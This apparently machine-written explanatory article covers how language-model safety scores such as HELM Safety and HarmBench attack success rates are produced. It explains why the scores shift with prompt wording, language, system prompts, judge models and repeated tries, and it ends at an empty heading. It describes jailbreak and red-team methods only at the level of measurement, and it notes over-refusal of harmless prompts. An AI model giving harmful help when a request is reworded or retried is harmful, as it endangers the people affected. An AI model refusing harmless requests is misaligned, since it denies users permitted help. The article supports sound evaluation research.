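# Estimated and third-party safety scores for language models: how reliable they are when no standardised test has been run

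## What a safety score is and where the numbers come from

A safety score for a language model is a number that summarises how the model behaves when someone asks it for harmful output, tries to trick it into producing such output, or checks its answers for prejudice. Developers publish safety scores in the reports that accompany new models, researchers publish them in papers, and leaderboards (public tables that rank models) collect them. Many of these scores come from the developer's own testing, from outsiders who tested under different conditions, or from a formula that estimates a missing score from other results, rather than from a standard test run on the model. How much a reader can learn from a score depends on how it was produced, but scores produced in very different ways can look the same in a table.

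### From a prompt to a leaderboard

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. In safety testing, an item is usually a prompt, such as a request for help with fraud. The *harness* is the software that sends the prompts to a model and collects the responses. Its settings determine, among other things, whether each item is preceded by a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). A *judge* then decides whether each response counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, but at scale it is nearly always automatic. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes automatic judges that use string-matching rules, general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or purpose-built classifiers such as Llama Guard.

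Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives xAI's model Grok 4 an overall safety score of 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means safer. This is the mean of its scores on the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a suite that a Stanford group released in November 2024. One of the five is HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues published in *HarmBench* (2024) to test how well models refuse. The HELM harness sends Grok 4 each request separately. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, had two language models rate each reply and took the mean of the two ratings. Grok 4 averages 0.40 across the HarmBench requests and scores between 0.92 and 0.97 on the other four benchmarks, so the overall score alone doesn't reveal its low HarmBench result.

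Other evaluators report similar results as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts to draw out harmful behaviour that the judge counts as successful. If 60 out of 400 requests produce a harmful reply, the ASR is 15%. A lower ASR is safer. Grok 4's HELM score of 0.40 does not convert directly into an ASR of 60%, because HELM gives half a mark to a reply that one judge passes and the other fails, while an ASR counts each attempt as a success or a failure.

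The *refusal rate* is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. Whether a high rate is good depends on the prompts. XSTest, another of the HELM Safety benchmarks, mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a software process. Refusing the harmless ones is a fault. Metrics also vary between benchmarks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of adversarial testing, lists ASR for HarmBench, refusal rates for XSTest, and a "safety score" or "harmlessness score" for others.

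### HELM Safety as a standardised run

In a *standardised run*, one evaluator gives every compared model the same prompts, settings and grading. HELM is open-source software for doing this. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), explains that the software stores benchmarks in one format and reaches models from many companies through one interface. The first release of HELM Safety covered 24 models and six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

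The published item counts for three of the five benchmarks have changed since the 2024 announcement. The table compares the counts in that announcement with those for version 1.17.0, which come from Stanford AIMS's pages for *BBQ*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *HarmBench*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*. Stanford AIMS is a laboratory that hosts HELM's results item by item.

| Benchmark | What the items test | Items, 2024 announcement | Items, v1.17.0 | How HELM scores it |
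|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social stereotypes in multiple-choice questions | 58,492 | 999 | Share of correct options |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, plainly harmful requests | 100 | 100 | Model judges |
| HarmBench | Requests for harmful behaviour | 321 | 400 | Model judges |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Prompts from past attempts to provoke a model | 38,961 | 995 | Model judges |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and dangerous lookalikes | 450 | 450 | Model judges |

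The two largest figures in the announcement are probably the sizes of the full datasets, and HELM runs about a thousand items from each. HarmBench grew from 321 items to 400, so its scores in the two versions may be based on partly different questions. Readers therefore need the version number to interpret a HELM Safety score.

Within one version, the models answer the same items under the same conditions. For BBQ, Stanford AIMS describes the conditions as forced multiple choice with no worked examples and a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest use no system prompt. The same judges also grade every model. The first release used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which Kaiyom and colleagues chose partly because other candidates declined to grade offensive text. When they tried several judges on the HarmBench replies of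 DBRX, one of the weaker models, GPT-4o returned a usable verdict every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 72.8% of the time. The failures were concentrated among the most harmful replies, so leaving those replies out would have inflated the weakest models' scores.

A standardised version of a test can differ from the original. According to Stanford AIMS, HELM sends each HarmBench request directly and grades the reply with its own judges, whereas the original evaluation applied 16 attack methods to the requests and used a purpose-built classifier. "HarmBench score" can therefore refer to two rather different measurements. Stanford AIMS also notes that SimpleSafetyTests originally ran under two system-prompt conditions.

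A high score does not certify a model as safe. Kaiyom and colleagues say their suite cannot do so, since it covers only some risks and none of them deeply. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except one, but both complied with that one, which asked for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money.

The group built the suite because it saw no standard in safety testing. Capability results, such as those for general question answering, already appeared on a handful of common leaderboards, but safety results did not. Developers who reported safety results tended to use their own narrow selection of tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and only 12 used to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. A later version of that review, *SafetyPrompts* (2024), covers 144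 datasets. Many tests existed, but nobody was responsible for making sure that the major models were all tested on the same ones.

That is still largely true. The American standards agency NIST sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). This exclusion extends to the automated testing of refusals, which makes up most of HELM Safety.

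Stanford CRFM announced in its *Maintenance Mode Policy* that HELM's leaderboards would receive no new evaluations from 1 June 2026, though volunteers would maintain the software. The current version of HELM Safety, 1.17.0, covers 81 models and dates from 24 November 2025, according to the wiki article *HELM Benchmark* on systems-analysis.ru. A model released after November 2025 therefore has no official HELM Safety score and will not get one unless the policy changes. Anyone can still run the software on a newer model, but CRFM warns that parts of it may break as companies change their interfaces.

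### Five origins of a published number

Suppose a company releases a model named Larch (an invented example), and a reader looks for its HarmBench score. The reader could find five numbers, all produced honestly and without mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means safer.

Larch's score of 0.72 in the HELM Safety table comes from a standardised run. This means Larch handled the test requests better than a model that scored 0.40 in the same table, because both received the same requests and the same judges graded their responses. The score does not measure how Larch would fare against a skilled attacker, since HELM does not disguise its requests.

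Larch's release report gives a first-party score of 0.91, meaning that the developer ran the test itself. The developer may have added a system prompt that urges caution or picked a more lenient judge, so the score shows that Larch can reach 0.91 under conditions its maker chose. If the same report gives the company's previous model 0.80 under those conditions, the improvement is more informative than either score alone, but comparing the 0.91 with another company's HELM score is not informative. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, caution that vendors' scores may be optimistic compared with independent reproductions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, flags any two published scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the scale. Larch's scores of 0.91 and 0.72 would be flagged because they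 differ by 19% of the scale.

A university team, using several attack methods and its own judge, reports an attack success rate of 55% for Larch, which becomes 0.45 when subtracted from 1. This is a third-party score from a run with different settings, and it is evidence that more than half of those attacks succeeded by that judge's criteria. It does not contradict the 0.72, because plain and disguised requests test different things. The two scores are not comparable, even though subtracting from 1 makes them look so. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons like this.

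A rival company then launches its own model and publishes a comparison table that lists Larch at 0.91, a figure copied from Larch's release report. Readers may take the matching scores as confirmation, but only one test took place. Such copying is common. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted 22 out of 40 technical reports that copied some or all of their comparison scores, and 8 that reran the other models under one set-up.

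A copied score can still be useful if it comes with details of its origin. The Future of Life Institute lists the HELM version and retrieval date alongside the scores it copied. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on a model's training, labels each copied capability score by type of source, omits any score without a stated benchmark version, and warns that the resulting table does not compare models under a common set-up. The warning is needed because one of its benchmarks uses a second language model to play the customer, and changing that model alone can move a score by up to 23.7 points on a 100-point scale.

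The fifth number, 0.80, is an estimate made without running HarmBench on Larch. A program calculated Larch's probable score from its results on other benchmarks and from how other models' scores on those benchmarks relate to their HarmBench scores. The estimate describes what is typical of models with results like Larch's, so it will miss any weakness that Larch's other results do not reflect.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose prediction tool BenchPress works on public scores of mixed origin, write that it predicts what the public record would extrapolate to, not what a controlled re-run would give. On that account, 0.80 is a forecast of the score someone would be likely to publish, not of the HELM figure of 0.72. They consider this good enough for deciding whether to run the test, which is a more modest use than ranking models by safety.

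### Why the run is missing

Estimates exist because most tests are never run or their results are never published. In the raw collection of public scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled, mostly from capability tests, only 7.6% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a value. Cost is one reason, as they report that an evaluation can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. The original HELM study of 2022, which was much broader than HELM Safety, took about $38,000 in fees to model providers and some 19,500 GPU hours, according to systems-analysis.ru. Using model judges in a safety test adds to the cost because another model has to read every reply.

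Testing also requires access. Most outsiders can test a model only if the developer releases it for download or opens an interface to it, which excludes models that a company keeps for internal use or for selected customers. Some evaluators get early access by arrangement. Kaiyom and colleagues report that two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but that the wider research community cannot corroborate the results.

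Models also appear faster than evaluators can test them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on their safety practices, stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025 and so left out Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the institute's copy of the HELM Safety scores, two of the eight columns, for the Chinese models GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, contain only a note that HELM had not evaluated them.

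Once a provider withdraws a model version, nobody outside the company can go back and run a missing test on it. A score for its successor is no substitute, even if the name stays the same. Kaiyom and colleagues specified that their top-ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the version of 20 June 2024, not the newer one of 22 October. HELM's software has also dropped "many deprecated models", according to a change log mirrored in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*.

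Finally, somebody may have run the test but kept some or all of the results private. The UK's AI Safety Institute reported results for five language models without naming them, as Kaiyom and colleagues complain, so readers can't match the scores to the models. A developer can also run a safety benchmark and publish only the results that look good. Statisticians call such gaps *missing not at random*, meaning that a value is missing for a reason related to the value itself. If weak results go unpublished, the published scores will be better than the true average, and an estimate based on them will tend to be too high.

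## How the test set-up changes a measured safety score

A model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, depending on how the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator chooses the wording and language of the requests, the system prompt, how the model generates its replies, who judges them, and what instructions the judge follows. The model's exact version and any filters on the service that hosts it also affect the score. Researchers have measured most of these effects by changing one setting while holding the others fixed. The effects below are in points on a 100-point scale, so a harmful-response rate that goes from 10% to 15% has risen by 5 points.

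### Prompt wording

Most benchmarks word each request in only one way. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that wording matters, using 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and an older collection, AdvBench. Each request had five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical version. Five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) received identical prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply gave usable harmful help. A human annotator labelled 185 of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and largely agreed with them.

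No form was the most dangerous for every model. Paraphrasing raised GPT-4o's harmful-response rate by 1.6 points and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 5.1. The indirect version lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate further, from 18.9% to 6.8%, but the judge rated only 82.4% of the indirect versions as keeping the original's harmful intent, so some were milder requests. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six showed a statistically significant difference, and only one of those was an increase. The comparisons could only detect fairly lopsided effects, so the other 14 don't show that wording made no difference.

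However, each model failed on different requests depending on the form they took. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help on 14.9% of the requests in their original wording, its worst form, and on 27.8% in at least one of the five forms. Across the five models, this combined rate exceeded the rate for the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points.

A combined rate can never be lower than the worst single rate, and a model with five chances to fail may fail more often by luck alone. To check for luck, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of 0. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, so the extra failures in those two models seem to come from the wording. The team did not repeat the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap.

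The single-wording rate applies to a user who asks once, and the combined rate applies to a user who rephrases after a refusal. The combined rate also depends on how many forms the evaluator tries. On average, one form exposed about 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and three forms exposed about 85%. Those percentages are specific to this set of forms, most of which came from the same translation software. A sixth form could have exposed more failures.

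Rewording affects harmless requests too. For 6% to 18% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the models answered the original but refused at least one version reworded by the same process.

Wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards has a larger effect. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models the HarmBench requests both directly and with text added by an automated attack. The attack lowered the safety score of every model, by 8.4 points for GPT-4o mini and by 35.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also changed the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 5 points higher than GPT-4o mini on direct requests but about 16 points lower under attack.

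### Language

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, translating the requests into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's harmful-response rate from 7.6% to 13.5% and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. GPT-4o-mini therefore looks safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro in English but less safe in Chinese. The other three models' rates changed by about one percentage point or less.

The language of the requests can greatly change a model's safety score. *PsychoSafe* (2026) gives results for a Qwen3.5 model on SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. The model complied with 15.6% of the requests in French, 16.9% in Chinese, 29.5% in Malayalam and 34.7% in Tamil. A "multilingual" safety score therefore depends heavily on which languages the evaluator included.

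Some of the difference between languages could come from the judge misclassifying replies. Zhou and colleagues checked this by comparing their judge with the human annotator in each language. Agreement on harmful replies, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixed form. The judge was a little less reliable in the latter two, though the samples were small.

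### System prompts

A system prompt that stresses safety usually lowers the harmful-response rate. In *PsychoSafe*, giving Qwen3.5 such a prompt reduced its compliance with three persuasive styles of request by 7.0 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest fall was from 59.3% to 46.2%.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports a larger effect in an older model, Llama 2-chat 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, adversarial prompts succeeded 92% of the time with no system prompt, 82% with one that stressed helpfulness, and 51% with the model's original prompt, which stressed safety. With Llama Guard as the judge, the rates were 95%, 93% and 74%. Compared with no system prompt, the safety prompt therefore lowered the success rate by 41 points when GPT-4 judged and 21 when Llama Guard did. The model's developers later dropped the safety prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless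 questions.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates two ways in which the safety scores of 13 models can improve. A model can get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can become more likely to refuse any request. System prompts mainly had the second effect. A cautious prompt can therefore improve a model's HarmBench score while making it answer fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, and an evaluator who runs only HarmBench won't see that second change. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a safety prompt on three models and found that all three gave safer responses, but the effect on harmless requests varied between models.

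### Sampling and the form of the reply

The little randomness that remains at a temperature of 0 can have a negligible effect on safety verdicts. In Zhou and colleagues' repeat runs, 98% of DeepSeek-V3's replies differed in wording, but no verdict changed. That result doesn't hold at the higher temperatures people often use. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Hughes and colleagues in which about 20% of successful attacks failed when repeated.

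The maximum reply length can affect a safety score more than randomness does. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing it could move the attack success rate by up to 30% when they used an older kind of judge that searches replies for set phrases. They concluded that comparisons between earlier papers were close to meaningless because each had chosen its own limit. HarmBench fixes the limit at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Zhou and colleagues used 256 and note that this may have cut off some replies before the harmful part.

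Many recent models can also write out their reasoning before answering. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests two models with this mode off and on, using plain AdvBench requests. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses fell from 99.0% to 97.3%, and Pangu-Embedded-7B's fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. Pangu's refusal rate with reasoning on was 86.2%, so at least 11% of its responses must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. Its refusal rate would therefore make it look safer than its safety rate would. Two models are too few to show how large the effect of reasoning usually is.

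### The judge model

Automatic judges differ in how often they agree with people. Mazeika and colleagues compared six of them with human labels on the same replies. Agreement ranged from 64% for a judge based on ChatGLM to 93% for HarmBench's own classifier. Llama Guard agreed with the human labels 67% of the time, and a GPT-4 judge 88%.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) ran safety tests on 26 small models, with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters. For 16 of them, both of HELM's original judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, scored each reply 1 for safe, 0.5 for ambiguous or 0 for harmful. On HarmBench, the judges gave the same score 75% of the time. One judge scored a reply safe and the other harmful in only 4% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether a reply was ambiguous.

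Even so, the two judges give different totals. Based on the counts that Shaik and colleagues published, GPT-4o classified 6.8% of the HarmBench replies as harmful and Llama 3.1 405B classified 15.6%. The average safety score drops from 0.66 to 0.61 when Llama replaces GPT-4o as the judge. The gap is smaller in the average because GPT-4o gave only half a mark to many of the replies that Llama classified as harmful.

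The ambiguous label makes the rankings of these models unstable. GPT-4o applied it to 55% of the HarmBench replies and Llama to 47%. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the ranking several times, counting ambiguous replies as harmful, safe or something in between, or leaving them out. Across these scoring rules, a model's rank varied by an average of 7.44 places with GPT-4o's verdicts and 4.50 with Llama's. These figures measure the effect of changing the rule under each judge, not the effect of changing the judge under the same rule. On SimpleSafetyTests, where ambiguous verdicts were rare, ranks moved by about one place.

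The label also partly measures general ability. On HarmBench a reply gets 0.5 when the model neither does what the request asks nor explicitly refuses. Small models often do this by producing irrelevant or garbled text. These ambiguous verdicts were more common for replies that were less fluent and less related to the request, and less common for models trained to follow instructions. A program given only properties of the prompt, the reply and the model could predict the label on HarmBench with 83% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. On HELM's scale, a model that answered every HarmBench request with nonsense could score 0.5, higher than Grok 4's 0.40. Larger models produce far fewer ambiguous replies, so the problem mostly affects small ones.

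### The judge's instructions

An evaluator who names the judge model but not the instructions it was given has left out something important. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one reply from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies under 12 sets of instructions. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, and either cast the judge as a safety expert or gave it no role. Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three ways without changing its meaning, and used the same definition of harm in all 12.

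DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on identical replies, depending on the instructions given to the judge. Most of this 24.2-point difference came from rewording. Three versions of the prompt all cast the judge as an expert and asked for a claim-by-claim assessment, but they produced rates of 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%. Across all six models, the rate varied by an average of 13.4 points over the 12 prompts and 10.8 points from rewording alone. Deliberate changes to the judge's method and role had a smaller effect, about 2 to 3 points.

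The third version of each prompt was nearly always the strictest. Zhang points out that it called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the others called it a "senior AI safety evaluator" or "expert in AI safety assessment". The job title can't be the whole explanation, because the third version was also the strictest for DeepSeek V3 when the instructions gave the judge no role. An evaluator would have struggled to predict from the wording which version would double the score.

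The effect varied by model and topic. GPT-4.1's score moved by only 2.1 points and MiniMax M2's by 4.2, probably because few of their replies were borderline. The copyright score swung by 39.6 points, while no other harm category swung by more than 5.4. The same judge can reasonably give different verdicts on whether a close paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful. Since copyright accounts for a quarter of HarmBench's requests, much of the instability in the total score may come from copyright.

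Zhang had no human labels, so he could test which conclusions held when the judge instructions changed, but not which instructions were right. DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe in nearly all of Zhang's resamples of the requests. The order of the safer models was less stable. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in 83.6% of the resamples, and MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1, the two safest, in 51.5%. The HELM scores that the Future of Life Institute copied in 2025 include a similarly close pair on HarmBench, Llama 4 Maverick at 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.65. A reworded judge prompt could easily reverse their order, but would be much less likely to reverse that of GPT-5, at 0.98, and Grok 4, at 0.40.

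Zhang also ran a second experiment with three judge models, in which the choice of judge mattered less on average than the wording of the judge's instructions. Replies judged by GLM-5 had an average harmful rate of 14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, but these averages aren't directly comparable because GLM-5 received all the third versions, the strict ones. Averaging Zhang's main results for those same four prompts gives Sonnet a rate of 17.0%, so GLM-5 was about 3 points more lenient than Sonnet on equal instructions. MiniMax M2 was also about 3 points more lenient than Sonnet on the prompts it received.

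### Model version and provider filters

Mazeika and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0613 and the newer 1106. Direct harmful requests succeeded 21.3% of the time on the older version and 33.0% on the newer one, while the success rate of attacks that people had written and shared online fell from 24.5% to 2.8%. Which version was safer therefore depends on the test, and a score for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" is ambiguous without a version number. A judge model accessed through a company's service can also change without warning, which is partly why Mazeika and colleagues trained their own classifier.

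The company that hosts a model may also add filters that block certain requests or replies. An effective filter lowers the measured attack success rate without changing the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues could not remove the filters on the Claude and Gemini interfaces, so their scores for those models reflect the model and filter together, and they couldn't measure how much the filters affected the scores. To the best of their knowledge, their GPT scores reflect the model alone. If a model can also be downloaded, a score from a filtered service may overstate how safe it is when someone runs it on their own computer.

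### Two tests called HarmBench

The HarmBench scores on HELM and in the original paper differ in several of these settings. HELM uses direct requests, which are only one of the 16 methods the original paper uses for text models. HELM also scores the responses with two general-purpose judges, while the original paper uses a classifier built from Llama 2 13B.

The choice of test method can greatly change a model's measured safety score. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0.8% of direct requests in the original study and with 32.5% under the most effective attack.

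The grading rules also differ. The original classifier counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if it is incompetent, such as malware that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to keep safety separate from ability, whereas HELM's half marks mix the two for small models. For copyright requests, the original uses a program that checks whether the reply reproduces the protected text. This avoids the judgement calls that made copyright results so unstable in Zhang's study.

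Mixtral 8x7B appears in both sets of published results, so it gives a rough idea of how much scores still differ when both tests use direct requests. In the original study, about 47% of requests succeeded, which would be a safety score of about 0.53. Kaiyom and colleagues gave it 0.45. The difference of 7 or 8 points could come from the judges, the half marks or a different selection of requests.

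Other names on HELM's list also refer to more than one set-up. According to Stanford AIMS, the original XSTest used two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge with a four-level scale, while HELM uses its standard judges. Stanford AIMS also notes that the Anthropic Red Team data began as a record of live attacks, but HELM replays the transcripts as fixed prompts.

### Sizes of the effects

In the table, a plus sign means that the change made the model look less safe. The rows come from different models and tests, so they show the rough size of the effects but cannot be used to correct a score. The effects also cannot be added together, because one setting can alter the effect of another. For Llama 2-chat 7B, changing the judge moved the score by 3 points with no system prompt and by 23 points with the safety prompt.

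| Setting | Change | Effect in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Original to paraphrase, five models | −5.1 to +1.6 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Prompt wording | Worst single form to any of five forms | +3.3 to +12.9 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Prompt wording | Direct request to automated attack, nine models | +8.4 to +35.2 | Kaiyom and colleagues |
| Language | English to Chinese, five models | −7.1 to +5.9 | Zhou and colleagues |
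| Language | French to Tamil, one model | +19.1 | *PsychoSafe* |
| System prompt | Safety prompt added, Qwen3.5 model | −7.0 to −13.1 | *PsychoSafe* |
| System prompt | Safety prompt added, Llama 2-chat 7B | −21 or −41, depending on the judge | *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* |
| Sampling | Five repeat runs at temperature 0, two models | 0 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Reply length | Different limits, phrase-matching judge | Up to 30 | Mazeika and colleagues |
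| Reasoning mode | Off to on, two models | +1.7 and +24.8 | *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* |
| Judge model | GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 405B, share of replies called harmful | +8.8 | Shaik and colleagues |
| Judge instructions | Lowest to highest of 12 prompts, six models | 2.1 to 24.2 | Zhang |
| Judge instructions | Rewording alone, six models | 2.1 to 20.1 | Zhang |
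| Model version | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 to 1106, direct requests | +11.7 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Model version | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 to 1106, human-written attacks | −21.7 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Provider filters | Filter present or absent | No measurement | Mazeika and colleagues |

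## When two attack success rates can be compared

The set-up can move a score by tens of points, so a gap between two published attack success rates (ASRs) may not reflect any difference in safety. In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that comparing two ASRs is sound if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) went further and advised against comparing ASRs across time, settings or systems in general.

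### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start from a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these figures to estimate survival among future patients in a wider population. Statisticians call the true quantity being estimated the *estimand*. If one figure were for two-year survival and the other for three-year survival, the estimands would differ, and the comparison would be worthless however many patients took part.

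Three things define the estimand of an ASR, and Chouldechova and colleagues call them together a probabilistic threat model. The *success criteria* determine what counts as a harmful reply. Ideally these would be the rulings of an expert who knows the relevant policy perfectly, and the judge in an actual test is an imperfect substitute. The *distribution of goals* is the range of harmful requests that matter and how common each kind is. A benchmark's requests are supposed to be a sample from it. The *conditions of attack* include the number of tries and the attacker's access to the model. The estimand is the probability that an attacker working under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that distribution, according to those criteria.

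Their first condition for a comparison is *conceptual coherence*, which requires that the two estimands be comparable and that comparing them bear on the claim. The second is *measurement validity*, which requires that each ASR measure its own estimand accurately.

Using the same procedure for both systems does not guarantee either condition. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's questions, comparing its score on that benchmark with the old model's is no longer fair. Different procedures can also give comparable results. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both versions use the same definition.

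### Rates that count different things

When each request gets several tries, many studies count the requests that succeeded at least once rather than the share of tries that succeeded, which makes a higher rate easier to reach. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study of Llama 2 13B Chat in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG.

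For GCG, the team generated one reply per request and judged it. For Generation Exploitation, it generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking of the 392, and judged that one. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent replies would include a harmful one 98% of the time. The 58-point gap is therefore poor evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better method, though it may be. A fairer test would have generated 392 replies per request for GCG as well.

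Chouldechova and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of extra tries. They used the same 100 requests as Huang's team and generated 49 replies to each under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-try success rate stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

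This is because the average hides differences between requests. With little randomness, a request tends to succeed every time or fail every time, so repeating it adds almost nothing. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests, but more of the requests that had always failed gained a small chance. The average barely changed, but more requests could succeed with enough tries. Most of the increase in vulnerability that Huang's team had attributed to certain settings came from combining random replies with many tries. The pattern was less clear in the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the one-try rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

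Repeating an unmodified request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods with about 50 tries per request, but tried the unmodified requests only once for comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries too, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

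A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, but Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. According to a judge that looked for specific and convincing help, none of their 50 unmodified requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B on the first try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at about 42%, though by an informal standard. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent replies as successes.

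Some researchers count a request as a success only if the attack works on every try, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does, so the rate falls as the number of tries rises. In some papers, "Top-1" means the share of requests for which at least one attack prompt succeeds, while in others it means the success rate of the single best prompt across all requests.

### A worked example of repeated tries

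Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, are given the same harmful requests. Each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding against Alder and a 20% chance against Birch. For simplicity, assume that attempts are independent and that these chances are the same for every request.

If the chance of success per try is p, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For ten tries against Alder, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An evaluator who tests Alder ten times per request and Birch once will report 40% for Alder and 20% for Birch, although any single try is four times as likely to succeed against Birch.

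| Tries per request | Alder | Birch | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 49 |
| 50 | 92% | Almost 100% | 8 |

Alder looks safer in every row, where both models face the same number of attack attempts. The size of its lead depends heavily on that number, so "15 points safer" means little unless the number of attempts is also given.

Real requests don't have equal odds of success, and the formula that assumes they do gives the highest rate possible for a given average. Alder's average of 5% could also arise if half the requests succeeded 10% of the time and the rest never did, in which case ten tries would give 33%, not 40%. If a tenth of the requests succeeded half the time and the rest never did, ten tries would give 10%. If 5% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 5% however many times the evaluator tried.

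The ranking of attack methods can reverse for similar reasons. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the model Vicuna, a method that could use up to 25 replies per request scored 64%, and one that used a single reply scored 32%. When both could use at most five, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The change also left the first method with fewer separate searches, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The team did not repeat the runs.

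### Rates that measure the wrong thing

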